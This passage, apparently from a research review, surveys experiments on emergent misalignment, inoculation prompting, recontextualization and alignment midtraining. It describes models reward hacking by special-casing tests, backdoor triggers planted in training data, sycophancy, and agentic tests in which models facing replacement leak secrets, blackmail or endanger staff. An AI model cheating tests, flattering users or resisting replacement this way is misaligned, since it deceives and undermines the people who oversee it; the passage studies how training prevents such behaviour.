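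Li, Dai and colleagues also argue that the models have not acquired a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil in the system prompt, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But individual models in the −0.08 average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. An instruction to be evil is also present in every conversation, while a fine-tuned model has to draw on what it learned from code, so it could have acquired a character that appears mainly in situations like those in training.

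Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the effect of similar tasks from the effect of similar subjects. They built 12 small datasets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts with both good and harmful answers. Models trained on the harmful answers from one dataset were usually most misaligned on the same task, and the subject made less difference. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, but its summaries of medical texts were less harmful.

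To control everything, the researchers then built an artificial language and trained a small model on it from scratch. Each task had two acceptable answers. In one task, for example, the model could repeat either the first or the last step of a sequence. They trained the model to prefer one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the other kind, which they labelled misaligned, for a single task and subject. Misaligned answers also became more common on other subjects.

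How far it spread depended on how well the model had learned the task. Across six tasks, it spread furthest from those the model had performed most accurately. For the easiest task in another version of the language, the second answer rose by 15–18 percentage points on other subjects, whether it had made up 32.5% or 100% of the pre-training data. For the hardest task, the increase grew from about 7 points to about 15 as that share rose. This may be one reason insecure code affects large models most, since they have presumably learned to program better.

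Neither answer in the artificial language is malicious, and the model has never read about a person, so a narrow change can evidently spread even when there is no character to infer. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a related explanation for ordinary models, reporting that a model can learn bad behaviour confined to the training task, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient. It also reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, so explanations that now make it look natural have the benefit of hindsight.

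Askin and colleagues found an even clearer case of training data influencing a model without inference. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to misbehave, had it solve math problems, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the solutions. The copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 26%, though a person reading the solutions would have no reason to suspect that a misaligned model wrote them. The aesthetic preferences Woodruff used, by contrast, did not come from a misaligned copy of the model being trained, and they affected two unrelated models.

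None of this explains the educational control. Its requests contain ordinary sentences about students and courses, which should make them closer to everyday questions than a bare coding template is, so distance alone would seem to predict more misalignment. The difference between the tasks explains the result better. In *insecure*, the user wants help and gets something harmful, and most of the test questions also come from someone who wants help. In the educational data, the user asks for a flawed example, which the test questions don't do. But the code is the same in both datasets, so this explanation works only if the model distinguishes the tasks by what the user wants, which makes it hard to separate from the claim that the model infers the user's intention.

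### What changes along with the reason

A stated reason changes at least four things at once. The user now wants the flaw, so an assistant that supplies it is helpful rather than deceptive. The developer also has a more obvious reason to collect such examples, perhaps to build a tool for people who teach security. And the flaw becomes much more predictable. The table adds three requests that would separate some of these changes, each answered with the same flawed code.

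| Request | Does the user want the flaw? | Is the assistant deceiving the user? | Is there an innocent reason to collect such examples? | How predictable is the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help (*insecure*) | No | Yes | None is apparent | Hardly |
| Flawed code for a class (*educational-insecure*) | Yes | No | Yes | Very |
| Flawed code, with no reason given | Yes | No | Unclear | Fairly |
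| Flawed code for robbing a neighbour | Yes | No | None is apparent | Less, because models often refuse |
| Safe code, from a teacher of security | No | Yes | None is apparent | Hardly |

The first two rows differ in every column, so the original experiment can't show which difference matters. Training on the third kind of request would test whether the reason has any effect beyond that of the request itself. The last row still mentions teaching but doesn't ask for a flaw. If the second referee is right that benign cues protect the model, a model trained on this data should also stay aligned on unrelated questions. If the deciding factor is deception, it should become as misaligned as one trained on *insecure*.

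Predictability is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can compute it before training. A flawed function is mostly the same as a sound one, so nearly all the surprise comes from a few tokens, such as the missing backslash. Holding the probability of those tokens constant would rule out surprise as an explanation, but it would not separate the user's intention from the developer's, because a user who wants flawed code for a class also gives the developer an innocent reason to collect it.

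## Training prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour

The requests in the educational dataset differ from ordinary ones in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference protects the model. Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, adds only a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait. Researchers can change that instruction one word at a time while keeping every training response the same.

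### Capitals without Spanish

Tan and colleagues introduce the method with a dataset of short maths problems whose answers are correct but written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data also responds in capitalised Spanish in ordinary conversation. If the developer wants only the capitals, the data doesn't show this, because every example has both traits.

The researchers put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every example and changed nothing else. They fine-tuned the model, removed the prompt and tested the model on everyday requests. It answered in English, often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers. With the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

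The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often it displayed just one of the two habits when the test prompt told it to be a helpful assistant and to be concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither habit mentioned | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

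Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%, so the separation depends partly on how one tests for it. The method also works when the habits appear in different examples. GPT-4.1 trained on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples had a prompt about speaking Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

A person could get the same result by thinking about causes. If a clerk writes all her letters in Spanish and in capitals, and her manager left her a note telling her to write in Spanish, the note explains the Spanish, but the capitals are probably her own idea. But the surprise account makes the same prediction. Once the prompt has made Spanish words likely, most of the model's remaining error is in the capitals, so it mostly learns to write in capitals.

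### An evil prompt for three datasets

Tan and colleagues then tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, Woodruff's collection of unpopular tastes, and a set of small acts of reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Riché and Warncke reproduce an example in which a user says that a glossary will be judged by its number of terms, and the assistant pads it by defining the same things twice under different names.

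The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three smaller models, each with 6.9 billion weights.

Tan and colleagues' models still learned the narrow behaviour, and they kept writing insecure code and expressing odd tastes without the prompt. This is evidence against the idea that the prompt merely acts as a trigger, because if everything the models learned depended on that trigger, they would not have written insecure code without it. The evidence isn't decisive, since the coding requests in the test resemble those in training and could serve as a second trigger.

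The prompt's wording also fits poorly with the idea that models infer the developer's purpose. Unlike a teacher's request, it gives no innocent reason for flawed code. Taken at face value, the phrase "malicious, evil assistant" above 6,000 examples suggests that the developer wants such an assistant. A model that drew this conclusion should have become more misaligned.

An explanation based on what the model infers about the assistant's character works better. Marks and colleagues think that inoculation prompts explain away the evidence of malice, but that applies here only if the model treats the evil prompt as a request to play a role, because obeying a sincere order to harm people would still be evidence of bad character.

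The surprise account requires only that the prompt make the bad response more likely, whether or not the order is innocent. Prompts with the opposite moral tone should therefore work too. They did in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), where models that learned to reward hack under prompts presenting hacking as aligned behaviour ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack.

The unpopular tastes are the best evidence here that the model infers a character from the data. The prompt doesn't mention music or architecture, and nothing in the data is harmful. The word "malicious" can make a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos less surprising only if the model already associates such tastes with malicious characters. The reduced surprise may explain why the model learns less with the prompt, but that association explains what it would have learned without the prompt.

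### Which words matter

To find out what a prompt has to say, Tan and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code with four different instructions.

| Instruction | Did it prevent broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Yes |
| The model writes code for users, and "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" | Yes |
| The model writes code for users, and "users often ask you to write code" | No |
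| A meaningless marker | No |

The middle two prompts open with the same sentence and close with the same assurance that, outside of code, the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. Only the prompt that also mentions errors protects the model, so the assurance alone is evidently not enough. That prompt gives neither the assistant nor the user a motive for the errors, innocent or otherwise. The result shows that a prompt can work by describing a behaviour without giving a reason for it. It does not rule out an inference about character, because a reader might still take the errors to be a defect rather than deliberate.

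Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than their meaning would suggest. "You are malicious." almost eliminated misalignment, while "You are evil." had much less effect, though a person would conclude roughly the same thing about an assistant from either. Perhaps "malicious" makes insecure code more likely than "evil" does, since it is a standard word in computer security, but Tan and colleagues did not report the probability of insecure code under each prompt, which would settle this.

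They also tested prompts on the data described earlier, in which insecure code appears only after a special marker. Such a marker is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the training data. Half of the 12,000 examples contain secure code and no marker.

An instruction to be evil only when the marker appeared made the marker much less effective, as did one that referred to "an unusual token" instead of naming the marker. A plain instruction to be evil had much less effect. This makes sense if it matters how well the prompt predicts the training examples. A developer defending against a hidden backdoor doesn't know which examples are poisoned and so has to put the prompt before all of them, including 6,000 examples of secure code that an instruction to be evil predicts poorly.

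The same reasoning may explain why, on this data, a prompt about an unusual behaviour worked if it mentioned an unusual token but did little if it mentioned only fine-tuning. A prompt that mentions only fine-tuning doesn't specify when the behaviour occurs.

In an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. Fine-tuning an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on these lists raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding a prompt about loving owls during fine-tuning prevented the increase. So did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

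An instruction to hate owls would not explain a love of them. Tan and colleagues conclude that the word "owl" matters here rather than the meaning of the sentence. This is consistent with the explanation based on surprise if any mention of owls makes the same numbers more likely. But a list of random numbers has no meaning a reader could use to judge its author, so data about code or medicine may work differently.

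Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) also tested irrelevant prompts in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly cruel answers, such as advice on breaking down someone's resistance by making them doubt their own sanity. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was about 92 without an added training prompt and about 32 when the training prompts asked for evil. The model kept 97% of the trait when the training prompts were random sentences and 95% when they were neutral instructions.

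Prompts asking for flattery gave less consistent results, with scores ranging from 12 to 84, so some instructions protect against a trait they never mention. Riché and Warncke likewise found that one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Using many rewordings of a successful prompt removed its benefit. Varying the prompt also weakened the protection when Grant and colleagues trained a model on flattering answers. The model's flattery score was 94 without protection, 41 when the training data rotated among three inoculation prompts, and 6 on average when it used only one.

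All three rotating prompts ask for the trait, so neither the surprise account nor an inferred intention obviously explains such a large difference. Some of the protection seems to come from repeating one fixed text. Repetition can't account for all of it, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that part of the protection persists even when the prompt is present at test time.

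### Alice and Bob

Tan and colleagues also made a prompt that worked only because of what the model had learned earlier. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Then they trained it on German answers under one of three prompts and checked which language it used when prompted as Bob.

| First stage of training | Prompt in the second stage, with German answers | Language as Bob afterwards |
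|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| None | "You are Alice." | German |

Under the neutral prompt, the German spread so widely that it replaced what the model had learned about Bob. Under "You are Alice.", it did not spread to Bob, because the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. The last two rows have the same prompt and answers in the second stage. If the model had only tied German to a fixed piece of text, the name should have stopped the German from spreading to Bob in both rows.

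The first stage also taught the model that the language depends on the name, which may have made it easier to keep Alice's German separate from Bob's Spanish. Adding a third character who speaks English in the first stage and German in the second would help test this. If her German spread to Bob, the expectation about Alice would be the likelier explanation for why Alice's German stayed separate.

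Nobody in this experiment has a reason for speaking German, so a prompt can protect a model just by leading it to expect the response, as the surprise account claims. Someone who favours an inference about character could reply that "that's how Alice talks" is also an explanation, though not one based on what anybody wants.

A second version of the experiment, in which Alice wrote in capitals and Bob wrote in Spanish, worked less well. Its second stage trained the model on capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." kept Spanish from spreading about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The prompt "You are Alice." should have left the model writing Spanish without capitals, but the average log-probability of such answers levelled off at around −5, or about 0.7%. It is unclear why "You are Alice." was a much weaker inoculation, since the first stage had taught both associations.

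### Cheating on tests and agreeing with users

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could still learn something useful from bad examples. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen-2-7B on programming problems that each came with one test case and a cheating solution that just returned the answer to that case. In the inoculation prompts, they asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs.

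With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after fine-tuning than before, although every solution it was trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well.

Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, is closer to the refund example. In each training example, a user proposes a correct solution to a maths problem and asks if it is right. The assistant praises the user, confirms the solution and works through the steps. The data therefore fits both "confirm correct solutions" and "agree with the user". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model agreed with users who were wrong.

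Most prompts stating that the user's solution was correct, or telling the model to behave as if it were, reduced the model's agreement with users. A plain statement that the solution is correct provides an innocent explanation for agreeing, one that has nothing to do with pleasing the user. Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement. The model seems to have learned less of whatever behaviour the prompt accounted for and the usual amount of everything else.

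This is some of the better evidence that the content of an explanation matters. However, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct." was much less effective, and it is hard to see what a reader would infer from one and not the other. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also questions how much the method achieves here. On a rebuilt version of the maths task that prevents shortcuts, inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer.

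A third experiment trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high rating and all the others had low ones. A prompt that pointed out this pattern helped the model ignore it later, while prompts that named food or shoe size instead did much worse. Accurately telling the model that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher ratings worked better than telling it to give them higher ratings, so a prompt doesn't have to request the unwanted behaviour.

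### Measuring surprise

Tan and colleagues support the surprise account by tracking log-probabilities during training. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H₂O, and measured how likely answers like "WATER" and "Agua" were under a neutral prompt. When the training prompt mentioned Spanish, answers like "WATER" soon became very likely, while answers like "Agua" quickly stopped gaining probability. When the training prompt mentioned capital letters, the pattern reversed.

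These curves confirm that the model generalised one habit but not the other. They don't show why, because every account of inoculation predicts that the unwanted habit won't generalise. A direct test would measure how surprising the training responses are with and without the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues come closer with a simple formula. Let $T_{\text{before}}$ be the strength of a trait in the original model, $T_{\text{prompted}}$ its strength in the same model when the inoculation prompt is present, and $T^*$ its strength in the training data. If training closes the whole gap between the prompted model and the data, and a share $k$ of that change carries over when the prompt is gone, then

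$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T^* - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

Suppose brevity is 20 out of 100 in the original model and 80 in the data, and $k = 1$. Training without an inoculation prompt raises the model's brevity to 80. If a prompt already raises it to 75, training adds only 5 points, and the finished model scores 25 without the prompt. If the prompt raises it to 90, training lowers brevity by 10 points, and the finished model scores 10, which is less brief than the original.

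The formula has no term for anyone's reasons. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, it was roughly right for 32 combinations of trait, data and prompt, with $k$ usually close to 1. When the researchers trained the model on playful, empathetic answers and inoculated against playfulness, the model didn't learn empathy either. The formula also explained this failure. Asking for playful answers already makes the answers more empathetic, which leaves less empathy to learn.

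If the formula is right, the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better training with that prompt should suppress it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.57 for cheating in the model Mixtral, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. These results are also consistent with an account based on inferred reasons, because a request that reliably produces a behaviour also explains it well.

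There were exceptions in both directions. Three prompts brought out a lot of sycophancy but were poor inoculations, so making a behaviour likely is not always enough. None of the cheating prompts led the original Qwen-2-7B to cheat, yet they worked when used in training. They may have made cheating more likely without making it the model's usual choice, and a count of cheats would miss that. *Inoculation Adapters* also found that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused. The prompt "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

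Grant and colleagues measured surprise directly, as average loss per token. The original model's loss on the cruel answers was 3.70. Prompts asking for evil reduced it to 3.36, which makes each token about 1.4 times as likely on average. Neutral prompts raised the loss slightly, to 3.83. The prompts that protected the model were the ones that made the data less surprising, as the account predicts.

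The same researchers tested a similar method that doesn't use words. During training, they added a direction associated with evil to the model's hidden states, and removed it afterwards. This lowered the score for evil to about 33, much as the prompts had, but raised the average loss to 3.97. A random direction of the same size raised the loss by nearly as much and gave almost no protection.

Some methods that supply a trait during training and remove it later therefore do not need to lower surprise. The average loss may also hide differences on the few tokens that express cruelty, because most tokens in a cruel answer are ordinary words. Grant and colleagues did not measure the loss on those few tokens separately, and they consider the mechanism of both methods unresolved.

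### Taking the request away

Inoculation adds a request to the prompt that was absent when the response was written. A developer can also do the reverse, generating responses under a prompt that contains a request and then training on them with the request removed. Recontextualization is the general name for generating a response under one prompt and training on it under another. Azarbal, Gillioz and other researchers applied it to reinforcement learning in 2025. Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its objective but not the purpose. Grant and colleagues cite work on production training by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) as a practical success for inoculation in reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a later finding that inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

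Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, used recontextualization to make a model worse. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by adding a special exception. A system prompt told the model to do this if necessary, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then discarded every solution that cheated and checked the rest by hand, leaving 146 honest examples.

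After training on these examples with the system prompt in place, the model cheated less often than before, but after training on the same examples without the prompt, it cheated more often on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The examples included the model's written reasoning as well as its code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" and then wrote an honest solution. Without the system prompt, this interest in the tests looks like the programmer's own preoccupation rather than obedience to instructions.

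This result fits well with the model inferring a character from the training data, but surprise explains it well too. The prompt made talk about tests likely, so removing the prompt made that talk more surprising, and the model learned more from it. Under either explanation, the training context had to account for the reasoning behind an answer, even when the answer was honest.

The same 146 examples also changed how much other models cheated. After training on them without the prompt, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated a lot before training, cheated less. Every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. Azarbal and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is not purely subliminal, since they would not expect a hidden signal in GPT-4o-mini's wording to carry over to a different base model.

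They also report that training on honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest examples with it. A reader of the post objected that this comparison is misleading, because a prompt that asks for cheating inoculates the model, limiting how much it learns from dishonest examples.

Several readers asked what would happen if the researchers trained on the code alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. If cheating still increased, the honest code itself would have to contain some trace of the prompt. If it didn't, the model must have learned to cheat from the reasoning, where the programmer was tempted to cheat but didn't.

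## Documents that tell the model why before it sees the examples

A developer can keep an explanation from becoming a trigger by writing it into separate texts and training the model on those before the examples. Researchers usually have a language model generate thousands of these texts, such as memos, news articles and forum posts, and call them synthetic documents. When the model later trains on the examples, the explanation isn't in the prompt, so it can affect the model only through what the model has already learned.

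### Pangolin answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, showed that a description alone can change what a model does. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers every question in German, and Aardvark, which responds to a country's name with its dialling code. They fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their replies, and then asked it to reply as each of them. To pass the Pangolin test, the model had to answer an English question in German, though the prompt didn't mention German.

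After training on 300 copies of each description, the model was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without training. Training on 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the figure to 17%. Even small models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine facts from two documents. The best model was right 9% of the time on this version.

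In another experiment, a description changed what a model learned from rewards. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions, then used reinforcement learning with a prompt that named Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward for a review $y$ was

$$R(y) = s(y) + 10\,g(y)$$

Here $s(y)$ is how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and $g(y)$ is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. A model trained on everything except the descriptions of Pangolin never learned that writing in German raised the reward, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. A model that had also trained on the descriptions was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, and its reward reached 9.16. The descriptions had helped it find the rewarded behaviour, but it then tended to answer in German as the other chatbots too.

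### From the behaviour back to the description

Because the prompt named Pangolin, the model only had to produce the behaviour. A learner trying to work out a developer's purpose has to reason in the opposite direction, from the behaviour to whatever would explain it. This is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn might conclude that it has probably rained, because rain would explain the wet grass.

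*Out-of-Context Abduction* gives some support for this ability, but only for Pangolin, the one chatbot that GPT-4o could recognise from examples in its prompt. After training on the descriptions, the model called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more replies in German.

A second experiment put the examples into training as well. Two copies of GPT-4o went through seven rounds of fine-tuning, with 50 answers in each round. In the first round, 30–40% of the words in these answers began with a vowel, and the share rose each round until it passed 90%. One copy had already been trained on descriptions of three chatbots, including Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The answers never mentioned Axolotl. After four rounds, 50% of the words this copy produced began with a vowel, while the other copy took all seven rounds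 to reach that share.

This is roughly what one would expect if the first copy had recognised what the training was for. Using Bayes' rule to infer someone's goal from their behaviour requires a list of possible goals, and the descriptions had added "be like Axolotl" to that list. But if recognition explained the faster learning, the model should have identified itself as Axolotl more and more often. Its use of the name rose for two rounds and then kept falling, and by the sixth round it was lower than before training began. The model may have been forgetting the descriptions as training went on.

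*Cross-context abduction*, a forum post with an earlier version of these results, gives a simpler possible explanation, which is that training on texts that mention Pangolin and German together brings the two closer in the model's internal representations, so that either makes the other more likely. The model would then connect German replies with Pangolin without reasoning about who would give them. The later paper suggests that the two explanations could be distinguished with questions that association alone should not be enough to answer, such as which chatbot would *not* have given these replies.

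### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The chatbot descriptions covered what each chatbot does but not why. Li and colleagues added the reasons with a method called model spec midtraining. It starts from a model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. During midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

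The cheese conversations show preferences without explaining them, so researchers wrote two specs with different explanations, one based on affordability and the other on a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

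The fine-tuning data was identical, so nothing in it can account for the difference. Surprise doesn't obviously explain it either. Documents about cream cheese may make the trained answers more likely before fine-tuning, so the model learns less from them, but that doesn't determine whether the model comes to prioritize prices or America.

However, the documents alone might have produced both results. A model trained on many documents about an assistant with American tastes may express those tastes whatever it trains on next. Li and colleagues tested this with models trained on the documents and some general conversation, but not on the cheese examples. These models showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese examples.

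Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter test. Let $T(d, f)$ be the strength of a value in the finished model, where $d$ is 1 if the model trained on the documents and $f$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. If the documents change how the model interprets the conversations, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects:

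$$T(1,1) - T(0,1) - T(1,0) + T(0,0) > 0$$

For example, suppose a model prefers the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with only the conversations, 65% with only the documents, and 80% with both. The conversations alone add 2 points and the documents alone add 15, but together they add 30, so 13 points come from combining them.

They repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six models. In the table, an asterisk marks each result whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

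| Model | Extra effect on affordability | Extra effect on pro-American views |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the twelve effects are reliably positive, one of them barely, and none is reliably negative. So there seems to be an effect beyond the separate ones, but it is small and hard to predict. The model with the strongest result for affordability showed no effect for America, and vice versa. In three models, the American documents had more effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, so part of the unevenness may be noise.

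### An assistant about to lose its job

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can then try to prevent this, for instance by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

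For this experiment, the spec gave reasons for accepting replacement. It discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means, and Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models trained first on the documents, then on ordinary conversations with a single question and answer, which were very different from a long session with an email account. The comparison models received the same fine-tuning, including written reasoning, but not the documents.

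| Rate of harmful actions | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone fell far short of these results. But when the documents came first, even fine-tuning without written reasoning did better than fine-tuning with written reasoning and no documents. That could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and would rather not train on it directly.

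Documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data the models needed. Li and colleagues varied this from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5-32B did about as well with the documents as it did with 40 times as many examples and no documents. For Qwen3-32B, the factor was 60 without written reasoning and 10 with it. At the largest volumes, Qwen3-32B fine-tuned with reasoning did about as well without the documents as with them, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The test could no longer distinguish the two methods, so it is unclear whether the documents would still help on a harder test. Developers who have many good examples with reasons may need the documents less.

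These results hold up better than the cheese ones. Baines and colleagues found rates of 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B when they tested the original team's released models, and 6% and 11% when they did the fine-tuning themselves. They then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that went against the spec. Replacing 2% of the answers raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. Replacing 20% returned the model to its rate before this training. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and didn't return to its starting rate until 80% of the answers were replaced.

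### The same refusals with better reasons

Reasons can also go into the examples themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests much like the one above. Anthropic first generated thousands of scenarios that tempted an assistant to act unethically to achieve its goals, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misconduct rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

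They then generated new responses under a system prompt that told the model to think about its role, avoid deception and leave the final decision to people. They removed this prompt before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it now tended to explain why, where before it had often continued its work without explanation. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misconduct to about 3%. The result was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

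This is the same technique that made GPT-4o-mini cheat more after training on honest solutions, but with a wholesome prompt instead of one that encouraged cheating. In both cases, the model adopted the attitude of the prompt even though every action it was trained on was right. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing, and misconduct fell further. The surprise account predicts this, because good behaviour is less likely after such an instruction and so gives the model more to learn.

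In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the temptation instead of the assistant. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks for advice. The assistant replies thoughtfully, following Anthropic's constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that tempted the assistant itself, which had reduced misconduct to about 1%. The smaller dataset also did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. A model that had only memorised how to act in the tests would have learned little from advising someone else.

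As a final step, Claude rewrote each reply in the advice data with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no advice data. But rewriting can improve a reply in many ways besides its reasoning, such as by making the advice wiser. The two versions of the temptation data are a closer comparison because the assistant makes the same basic choice in both, though the responses still differ in more than their reasons.

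Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes the AI's thinking. Training on a large collection of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

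### A charter and 164 examples

Baines and colleagues wanted to know how firmly documents can fix a model's motive. They invented a world in which AI clerks decide which crew gets each trading voyage. A clerk may follow a charter, which assigns the voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and has further rules for ties, or it may choose the cheapest crew to make the most money. Because the ports, the charter and its vocabulary are all invented, a model can't have learned about them in pre-training.

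The researchers trained three base models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of documents about clerks who either followed the charter or sought profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions where the charter's choice was also the cheapest, and tested them on decisions where it wasn't. With 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model showed a stronger version of the cheese result. It followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents described charter-following clerks, and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they described profit-seeking ones.

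Then they changed 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, so that the clerk acted against the motive in the documents. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The profit-seeking model's rate of picking the cheapest crew fell to 46%.

Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, and for a developer it is, because real datasets are seldom 98% consistent. But a learner trying to infer what the developer wanted might well change its conclusion too. The ambiguous decisions are equally likely under either motive, so all the evidence about which one is right comes from the other 164. Suppose the documents made the charter a million times as likely as profit, and each conflicting decision is only twice as likely if the developer wants profit. Twenty such decisions would make the odds about even, and the remaining 144 would shift them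 further toward profit.

The model's statements in conversation fit less well with the idea that it changed its mind. After training on the conflicting decisions, it still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that obeyed it. A person who had concluded that the company wanted profit would presumably stop saying that the rules come first. The fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model assigns crews without changing much of what it says about the job.

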